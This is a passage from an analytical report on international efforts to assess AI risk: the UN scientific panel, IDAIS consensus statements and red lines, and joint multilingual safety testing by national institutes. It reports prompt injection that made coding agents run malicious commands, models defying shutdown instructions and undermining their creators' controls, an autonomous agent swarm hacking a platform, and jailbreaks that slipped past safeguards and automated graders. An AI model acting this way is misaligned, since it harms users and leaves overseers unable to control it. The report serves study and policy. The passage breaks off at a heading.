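The members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Fifteen are from countries in the Western European and Others Group, ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. No country has more than two members. Africa and Latin America account for 12 of the 40 members, compared with five of the 211 Delphi study participants whose region was recorded.

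Envoy Magazine's *The Illusion of Inclusion* argues that more than two thirds of the members come from the Global North or have dual nationality. The panel's own list gives one country per person, and by that count about half are from the North, even if all of Eastern Europe, Japan, South Korea and Singapore are included. The claim therefore depends on second nationalities, which the list does not show. The magazine's concern about where members trained and worked is better founded, since someone who left Senegal or Iran as a student may know little about how hospitals there use AI today. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) adds that meetings in Geneva and New York create travel costs and visa problems for some participants.

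The rules on conflicts of interest are less thorough than the rules on nationality. Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and UN regulations cover their conduct. These rules guard against orders from an employer, but they do less to address a member's financial dependence on one. Four members have their main job at a large American technology company, according to Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Such a company would lose money if governments came to see AI as more dangerous. The panel's first report names its donors but lists only a country beside each member's name, so readers have to look up members' employers themselves.

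### The vote on the membership

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not record a vote. The Inquirer reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Its delegate argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and competence. The United States also called the selection "non-transparent", as The Republic reported, although two of the members are American. Ukraine had a narrower concern, that the expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries,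 regretted the call for a vote, according to the United Nations.

The complaint about transparency is partly justified, because UN bodies narrowed 2,600 candidates to 40 before states saw a list. An elected committee would have made that step more visible, but it would also have given governments more control over which scientists were chosen. The charge of overreach is harder to justify, because the panel can only summarise research. Six months earlier, the United States had also let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote.

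### The preliminary report

The panel's elected co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report divides the subject into seven domains (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), and the table gives one finding from each.

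| Domain | Example of a finding |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | In one study, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | In Türkiye, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in maths practice but underperformed when tested later |
| Economic implications | Forecasts run from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation |
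| Security, systems and environment | Hidden instructions tricked AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims by AI models proved as persuasive as true ones |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI developers train and optimise models for only a small fraction of more than 7,000 languages |
| Management, governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real-world effects |

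Unlike the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the UN report discusses AI's benefits at length. It stresses that these benefits depend on the conditions in which the technology is used. In India, AI helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and this prevented blindness because a network of clinics was already in place to treat those who needed it.

### Confidence and disagreement

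The panel's mandate includes recording where scientists disagree, but its report mostly expresses likelihood with words such as "may" and "could" and has no defined scale like the IPCC's. According to a disclaimer, the text represents a "broad consensus" and members need not endorse every point. The report does not define that consensus numerically or include dissenting footnotes, which the International AI Safety Report allows, so readers cannot tell how many members doubted a given sentence.

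The panel conveys disagreement best where published studies conflict. It contrasts American workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment in exposed occupations has fallen by about 15% relative to others, with Danish data that show almost no effect. It takes this as evidence that institutions shape how AI affects jobs. They may well, but the American figure covers only the youngest workers, so the two results are not directly comparable. The panel also uses a large forecasting exercise with economists and superforecasters, which found that most of the disagreement among experts came from different views of how economies would respond to a given rate of AI progress, and much less from different views of the rate itself.

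The UN report is more one-sided on loss of control. It warns that the risk grows significantly as AI agents gain autonomy, and it cites laboratory cases in which systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Unlike the International AI Safety Report, it does not include the sceptics' case, so a minister who read only the UN report would not learn that specialists disagree about this risk.

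Some passages look hurried. The executive summary classes over 60% of jobs in 2018 as "new" compared with 1945, while a later chapter gives the figure as roughly 60% of American employment compared with 1940. More seriously, the main text gives 1.2% a year as the economists' median forecast of AI's contribution to productivity, but the footnote gives it as their forecast of productivity growth as a whole. A finance ministry would draw very different conclusions from the two descriptions. Outside reviewers might have caught these errors, but the panel postponed its wider consultation with external experts until after publication.

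The report also prescribes policy in places, despite a promise not to. It describes a shift from moderating content to regulating the design of AI systems as the most urgent change needed in governance. It calls a UN-based platform for dialogue "one promising option" and suggests that a global fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help. These may be good ideas, but a UN panel recommending more work for the UN lends some support to the American complaint of overreach.

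Another criticism concerns the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this wording hides the people who design and train the systems, and that governments will copy the omission into policy. Some of the panel's sentences do hide them, including one that says chatbots "have developed sycophancy" (a habit of flattering users) without mentioning the companies that trained them. Although the definition is weak on responsibility, the panel's findings are often clear about it. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage in which the panel attributes harm to design and deployment decisions, and the panel also notes that private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025.

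### Risks that differ by region

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concludes that the Global South, roughly the world's developing countries, is disproportionately exposed to AI's risks because it relies on foreign software and has fewer resources to limit the damage. It adds that models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little digital text, and that safeguards designed elsewhere may miss local forms of misuse, such as a mobile-payment scam in East Africa.

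Its most striking example comes from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and, in a message to patients about what they had received, antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. In 11 countries of the Global South, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes.

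The panel admits that the evidence is uneven. Economic studies concentrate on rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so policy based on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. But the report mostly treats the Global South as one group and does not compare how severe a risk is in, say, West Africa and South-East Asia. The regional differences in the 2024 poll suggest that such comparisons matter.

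### Geneva and the 2027 report

The panel was due to present its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue, and the United Nations (2026) expected more than 30 of the panel's members to attend. Governments could question the scientists there, but the panel had already published the text under its own authority, so attending is poor evidence that a government accepts the findings. The February vote is better evidence of states' views, although it concerned the panel's members and took place before they had written anything.

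Governments can still influence the panel's agenda because it has promised to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and to accept new tasks from member states. The panel also plans briefs on subjects including child safety, the environment and whether governance measures work. Its next annual report will inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page.

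The panel left some large questions open for that report. It could not say whether productivity gains in single tasks will add up to faster growth, or how AI will change the number and quality of jobs. It found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the danger of a deliberately caused pandemic remains poorly understood. The Delphi experts estimated a probability for such weapons, whereas the panel thinks the science does not yet support a confident conclusion.

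### How close governments should be

Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries during the talks that created the panel, describes a dispute over how independent it should be from governments. Developing countries wanted states to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides readily agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies.

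States could not agree on detailed procedures either, so they left them out. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides how to review drafts and handle conflicts of interest. The UN panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out such rules themselves. This lets them move quickly enough to produce an annual report, which would otherwise be impossible. But the people bound by the rules also write them, so Oweke thinks the panel's legitimacy depends on being open about its procedures.

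Many governments wanted to keep the panel at some distance from the UN as well, because UN agencies compete for money and for control of digital policy. They were unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, according to Oweke. The head of that office, Amandeep Singh Gill, still coordinates the secretariat. As a safeguard, the staff who help draft and edit the report answer to the panel on its content.

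The panel also depends on donors. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General had to support it from existing resources. When Guterres announced his nominees, a journalist pointed out that the UN had no money to spare, and he replied that he had no doubt funding could be found, according to a UN transcript. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body, have since paid for or supported the work. Nothing suggests that they influenced the findings, but a panel that needs donations every year would find it awkward to offend its few donors.

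### Four ways to assess a risk

The word "assessment" also leaves open who gathers the data, who judges them, and whether the result describes the world as a whole or each country separately. In a 2025 article in The Global Observatory, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who had led research for the UN's earlier advisory body on AI, distinguished four approaches to assessment that the UN already uses for other dangers.

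| Who collects the data | Who analyses them | Scope | Existing example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | United Nations | Global | IPCC | Can miss local conditions |
| United Nations | United Nations | National | Food insecurity monitoring | Expensive and hard to coordinate |
| National bodies | National bodies, then the UN combines the results | Both | Epidemic monitoring by the World Health Organization | Uneven or late reports |
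| United Nations | National bodies | Both | World Bank climate data portal | May produce no common judgement |

An assessment can lead directly to action, as in the case of food insecurity. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification places households in five phases, from 1 (little trouble getting food) to 5 (catastrophe). An area is given the highest phase that at least 20% of its people are in or above. For example, if 50% of a district's people are in phase 1, 25% in phase 2, 15% in phase 3, 8% in phase 4 and 2% in phase 5, the district is classified as phase 3, because 25% of its people are in phase 3 or above but only 10% are in phase 4 or above.

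Fournier-Tombs puts the trigger for intervention at level 2 of 5. This fits the scale if it means above level 2, because urgent aid normally begins at phase 3, while phase 2 calls mainly for protecting livelihoods. The district in the example would qualify. But if 6,000 people moved from phase 3 to phase 2, only 19% would be in phase 3 or worse and the district would drop below the trigger, even though 10,000 people were still in the two worst phases. A threshold makes it harder for governments to delay, but people in areas just below it can be overlooked.

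The chatbot that gives advice on medicines could have a threshold too. In the earlier example, 100 people per million users took a dangerous dose each month in a country with plenty of pharmacists, and 600 did in a country with few. If the UN offered help to countries with more than 300 per million, only the second would qualify. Both would qualify under a global assessment, which would use their average of 350, so national assessments direct help better.

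Most AI risks would be harder to score than hunger. Food monitors can count meals, malnourished children and deaths, but there is no agreed way to measure damage to public trust. Thresholds also fail for a danger such as loss of control, because the number of cases could stay at zero until it was too late to act.

Fournier-Tombs expected the panel to start with a global assessment and advised it to add national ones later, using measures that it could repeat every year. The preliminary report is global, but it does not rate the level of any risk. It contains figures that the panel could update, such as the American share of known AI computing power (75%), but most describe the industry and are of little use for measuring harm. Without a baseline, the panel will find it hard to show in its 2027 report whether any risk has risen or fallen.

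National assessments would also test the article's assumption that a country with little AI adoption has little AI risk. The children in the deepfakes were harmed by AI whether or not they used it themselves.

### One report or two

Pouget and colleagues published their two-track proposal a year before the resolution, in a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the University of Oxford. Under the proposal, the UN would run the slow track, which would fully involve governments and cover a broad range of AI issues. On the other track, scientists would write a yearly report covering only the risks of the most advanced AI. The two tracks would coordinate, for example by sharing some experts, but stay separate enough that politics did not slow the scientists down.

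There are now two reports, but they do not divide the work quite as Pouget and colleagues intended.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Subject | Emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI (2026 edition) | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| Authors | Writers under a chair, with over 100 contributors | 40 appointed members |
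| Governments' role | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Appoint the members |
| Leadership | Bengio | Bengio and Ressa |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN staff |
| United States | Nominated no adviser for 2026 | Voted against the membership |

The independent report closely matches the proposal. The UN panel is as broad as proposed but follows a different procedure: it works to a yearly timetable, and governments neither shape nor approve the text. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a UN process run only by scientists, because it might dilute the findings on risk and still lack the legitimacy that government involvement brings.

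The first of these fears looks exaggerated so far. The panel's executive summary plainly warns of catastrophic outcomes, though it has seven domains to cover and gives loss of control only a few paragraphs. The second fear seems better founded. The panel's members received 117 votes, but no government has accepted any of its findings, so any government can dispute the report without contradicting itself.

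In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a middle course, in which an expert committee would draft the annual report and a separate advisory council could review it and add footnotes. The footnotes would have recorded objections without giving anyone a veto. The panel writes its own rules, so it could still adopt something similar for 2027.

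Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, whose report repeatedly cites the other one and takes the idea of the evidence dilemma from it. This overlap should prevent needless contradictions and save work. Bengio also has less power at the UN, where he works with a co-chair and 38 other members, than over the International AI Safety Report, where he has the final say. But readers who distrust his views on catastrophe now have the same reason to doubt both documents. And where the UN report relies on the other one, governments that find the same warning in both don't have two independent assessments.

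## Joint statements by scientists from rival countries and companies

Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They wanted Chinese and Western researchers to build a shared understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to inform talks between governments. No government appoints the scientists who take part. By April 2026 the group had met five times and issued a statement each time.

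### How the meetings produce a text

The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, runs the meetings with a local partner. Each meeting lasts a few days and starts with a few dozen guests discussing the risks and what might reduce them. In Venice in 2024, the sessions covered early warning thresholds, AI safety institutes and ways to verify a developer's claims. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, these discussions became the basis of the statement. The scientists then present the agreed text to people with power. In Beijing they spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and company heads.

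Consensus here means signing a text, with no numerical rule like the one in the Delphi study. Anyone who dislikes a sentence can refuse to sign, so the drafters have good reason to keep only what everyone can accept. IDAIS publishes the signatories' names but not earlier drafts or a list of people who declined, so outsiders can't tell what the group left out.

The number of listed signatories rose from 19 in 2023 to 32 in Shanghai in 2025. Bengio, Yao and Russell signed all five statements. Some signatories work for competing companies. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun signed in Shanghai. Nobody listed as working for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek signed any of the first four statements.

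### From Ditchley Park to London

| Meeting | Main danger | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of the most advanced AI | Coordinated research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI that copies itself, seeks power, deceives, or helps with weapons and cyberattacks | Five red lines, and registration of the largest models |
| Venice, September 2024 | Loss of control and malicious use | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees, research on verification |
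| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people and escapes their control | Tests before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by criminals, terrorists and individuals | Stronger infrastructure, tests before release, delays where necessary |

Each statement placed the dangers nearer in time than the last. The Beijing signatories wrote of catastrophic risks "within our lifetimes". The Venice signatories thought highly capable systems were likely in the coming decades and possible at any time, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems "today already" showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls, and described examples. In the London statement, the time horizon was a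 year.

The London statement also focuses on a different source of danger, people who use AI for attacks that once required a state's resources. It mentions loss of control only briefly. Part of the reason is probably the evidence, reported by the signatories, that some of the most advanced systems can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. But attacks by criminals and terrorists are also easier for two rival governments to discuss, because neither has to accuse the other.

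The new emphasis is also closer to what worries officials in Beijing. In the opinion article *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers think less about human extinction than about deepfakes of political leaders, dependence on chatbots and social unrest. He adds that Chinese companies have limited computing power and so believe that runaway self-improvement is a long way off. He says cybersecurity is one of two large-scale threats that have received special attention in China.

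In London the scientists asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests before release and, if necessary, a delay. They thought voluntary commitments were not enough and wanted a legal agreement. They also asked for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material, which an attacker could use to build a pathogen. Each leading country would develop its own capacity to test models, which rivals should find easier to accept than inspecting each other's laboratories.

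### The Beijing red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the most specific of the early texts. It proposes five limits that no AI system should cross, and each depends on a term the statement does not define.

| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Whose approval counts |
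| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | How much is undue |
| Weapons | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | How much help is substantial |
| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss is serious |
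| Deception | Consistently mislead designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | How often is consistently |

The other four lines depend on the one on deception, because a test for weapons knowledge is worthless if the model can hide what it knows. A regulator could detect a breach of the cyberattack line before release, because it forbids an ability that testers can look for. The power-seeking line forbids an action, so a breach could be detected only after the system has acted.

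To enforce the lines, the signatories proposed that governments register models and training runs above a certain size or ability. A country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show through tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proof that a model would not cross the lines. Developers and government funders would also spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The statement does not commit the signatories' employers to any of these measures.

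In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The agents acted autonomously, so whether they crossed the Beijing line depends on whether the harm was "serious", which the statement does not define. Signatories could agree on the facts and still disagree on whether the agents crossed the line. A threshold such as 10 million dollars would have made the line much easier to apply, but the group would have had to agree on the number in two days.

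The line on self-improvement has a similar weakness. A company whose staff formally approve each step could claim to respect it even if they understood less and less of what they were approving. Chan writes that the leading American companies are intensely focused on using AI to develop better AI, and that Chinese companies are working on it too.

Sixteen months later in Shanghai, the scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Asking for verifiable red lines is an improvement on the Beijing text. The scientists had to ask again, which suggests that governments had done little about the first request.

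### Agreeing on research in Singapore

Experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree on what to study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The writers drew on existing research plans, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, and revised the text after several rounds of comments. They used "consensus" to mean broad agreement, which didn't require every participant to endorse every sentence. The paper sorts research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use.

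Scientists can agree on research topics without agreeing on the probability of disaster. One who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another who puts it at 30% can both want a reliable test for whether a model is hiding its abilities, even though they expect different results. Rival companies can also share such a test without giving away what makes their products better.

The disagreement matters again when someone has to fund the research. If the research would cut the risk by a tenth, the first scientist would expect the risk to fall by 0.1 percentage points and the second by 3 points. Both think the project is useful, but their estimates of its benefit differ by a factor of 30, and a government with a limited budget needs to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

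The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues lists contributors from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office and India's technology ministry. IDAIS has been narrower, and its first four lists name no Indian, African or Latin American institution. The two groups also overlap, so agreement between their texts is not independent evidence. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have put their names to texts from both.

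### What a signature proves

An IDAIS statement shows that some eminent researchers in China and the West accept the same wording. This is good evidence against the idea that only Westerners worry about losing control of AI, but very weak evidence of how many of their colleagues agree. If only 1% of 5,000 senior AI researchers held these views, there would be 50 possible signatories, about twice as many as signed in Beijing. The organisers choose the guests, so few sceptics probably attend. Some organisers also sign, including four Safe AI Forum staff members among the 31 signatories in Venice.

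The statements give no probabilities. The Venice statement warned only that loss of control or malicious use "could lead to catastrophic outcomes". Futurism found it strong on remedies but relatively vague about what the risks were and how they might arise. The London statement came closest to a forecast. Its signatories wrote that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year. Readers can check this in April 2027, though "certain" is vague enough that they may disagree about whether it came true.

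The same statement can differ between languages. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the London text in English and in an official Chinese translation. The stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English version, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. The differences look like slips, since each is about a factor of ten, but these are the only figures in the text for the size of the danger.

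The English and Chinese footnotes also define non-state actors differently, which could matter more in a negotiation. The English footnote defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that are willing and able to misuse AI, while the Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private hacking firm that works secretly for a government would fit the English definition but not the Chinese one, and Washington and Beijing would quarrel over this sort of case.

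The signatories also can't bind any government, and governments may have different priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes United Nations consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

### Influence on official talks

Officials have seen the statements. The organisers' account of the Beijing meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, though hosts tend to be polite and organisers tend to report success. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cites the first two statements in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). In Venice the scientists presented their text to a group of policymakers, and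 Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed it. None of this shows that a government changed a policy or a negotiating position.

The official talks between the United States and China in 2026 are a better test. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, writes that the two countries agreed to new talks at a summit in Beijing in May, but The Straits Times reports that they discussed the idea there without formalising it. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

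Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before the next round, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

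These plans resemble the scientists' proposals. The Venice statement proposed incident reporting, and the London statement called for tests before release and for arrangements between leading AI countries to share information about threats. But the resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because officials had other reasons to want the same things. The Hugging Face attack had just shown why one government might need to warn another about runaway agents, and Washington and Moscow had set up a crisis hotline in 1963. In November 2023, four months before the Beijing statement, American and Chinese leaders had also agreed to hold talks on AI.

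The best argument for unofficial statements is that they give officials language both sides can use. A phrase that scientists have already translated and argued over should be safer to propose to a minister than one that either government invented. Some official language may already reflect the scientists' wording. When Xi met Donald Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called on the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese title of the Shanghai statement also includes "human control". Yet the foreign ministry had already promised AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported in September, and the scientists may have taken their wording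 from officials.

Bessent gave a different account of what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen. He said humans should always take part in military decisions and AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. None of the Beijing red lines covers this, so a more likely source is the November 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

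The American and Chinese governments have not settled on a name for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their September announcements, in which the American text establishes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text establishes an "AI Dialogue". The White House said that the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

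If scientists influence these talks, it is probably through people who advise officials. The Chinese signatories include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and two specialists from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry. No serving American official appears on the first four lists. Bessent and He lead the dialogue within the trade consultations, where scientists have no obvious place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round. A negotiator's notes, or an official text that repeated one of the red lines, would be much firmer evidence of influence than similar wording.

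The governments have so far taken up the scientists' less demanding ideas, an alert channel and an exchange of testing methods, which leave each side free to develop whatever it likes. Analysts quoted by The Straits Times doubt that the rivals trust each other enough to use the channel well. The scientists' more demanding proposals would limit what each side can develop. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026), which would presumably include the international audits in the Beijing statement.

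## Joint testing by national AI safety institutes

Government institutes have tried to build a shared view of AI risk by running the same tests on the same models and comparing results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

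A day earlier they had published their principles in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). Risk assessments, they agreed, should be:

- actionable, so that they inform decisions, for example by comparing a risk with a tolerance level set in advance
- transparent about methods and results, as far as safety, privacy and trade secrets allow
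- comprehensive, covering many real harms with estimates that evidence could prove wrong
- multistakeholder, drawing on companies, civil society, academics and the people a risk may affect
- iterative, with repeats at regular intervals before and after a model's release
- reproducible, so that outsiders can check them.

The members added that their work "may involve conducting joint risk assessments". But each remained free to make its own assessments and to weigh risks against benefits for itself, so a joint assessment would not commit them to a joint conclusion.

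### Three testing exercises

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a proof of concept. According to Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, it tested one model on school mathematics, reading comprehension and a multilingual set of exam questions. None of these tests measures harm, but the pilot showed that the institutes needed to align their methods, and two larger exercises followed.

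| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Led by the US, UK and Singapore | All members except the US | All members except the US |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Four, all unnamed |
| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | 699 prompts on five kinds of harm | 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks, 119 hacking puzzles |
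| Languages | Several | Ten | Nine for fraud and data leaks |
| Graders | Not the focus | People, compared with one AI model | For fraud and data leaks, people compared with two AI models |

The named models all date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about today's most advanced models. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test.

### Safeguards in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the multilingual exercise. The institutes tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Their English prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (trying to trick a model into ignoring its instructions). They translated some or all of the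 prompts into each language. Speakers of that language then marked every answer as acceptable or unacceptable and noted whether it was a refusal.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English scores in all of them. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model scored only about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models scored lower in English than in the best other language, by about 8 points for one and about 14 for the other.

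A model's score for a language may include answers it gave in English. One model replied to half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, and one replied in English to over 75% of the Telugu prompts. Some Telugu answers were so hard to read that a grader could mark them as safe. A model can therefore score well because it understands a language poorly, and it might become less safe as its Telugu improves.

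### One task in two languages

One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used the more innocent-sounding *menyalin* ("copy"). Advice on imitating someone's handwriting is help with a crime when the user has asked to forge it, but could be a calligraphy lesson when the request is to copy it. A difference between the English and Malay results would then partly reflect the translator's word choice.

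Even a perfect translation would not solve the whole problem, because laws differ too. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts meant to test misuse no longer did so. T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, for instance, has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model can legally print all of it on request there. Doing so breaks the law in Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death and protects the poem until the end of 2035.

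Graders can also disagree about answers that are nearly the same. When asked how a rogue agent had disabled copyright protection, a model gave similar replies in English and French. The English grader thought the reply too vague to act on, while the French grader thought it gave usable instructions. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, but the rest may come from the graders.

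Institutes could write new prompts for each country, with local names, laws and habits of speech, and Vij and colleagues recommend moving toward this. However, the reason for testing together was to compare results across countries, and the more closely a prompt fits one country, the less comparable its score is with another country's.

### When human and automated graders disagree

Human grading is slow, so the institutes also had a separate language model grade the answers. Its labels differed from the human ones by more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The gap was widest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%), followed by Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%).

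This is partly because refusals in Farsi often begin with an explanation, since a blunt "no" may seem rude, and the automated grader missed refusals that did not come at the start of an answer. The grader also seems to have been biased by names. It flagged a Farsi ballad about a gunslinger with an Afghan name for endorsing illegal weapons, but accepted the English ballad, whose hero was called Caleb.

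The automated grader's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In Japan's results for 400 Japanese prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, people judged 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, and the grader caught 41 of them. It caught 11 of the other model's 30 unacceptable answers. A government that relied on the grader would have reported about 90% of the first model's answers as acceptable, when people accepted about 80%.

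Japan's institute thought the grader was promising as a screening tool because it never rejected an answer that people had accepted. That seems generous, since the grader also passed more than half of the unacceptable answers on this test.

The human grades are an imperfect standard as well. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The Farsi and Telugu results each rest on one person's grades. Graders could also see the automated verdicts while they worked, which may have made them agree with those verdicts more often than they otherwise would have. In the agent exercise, the organisers kept the automated verdicts on a separate sheet.

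### Testing agents

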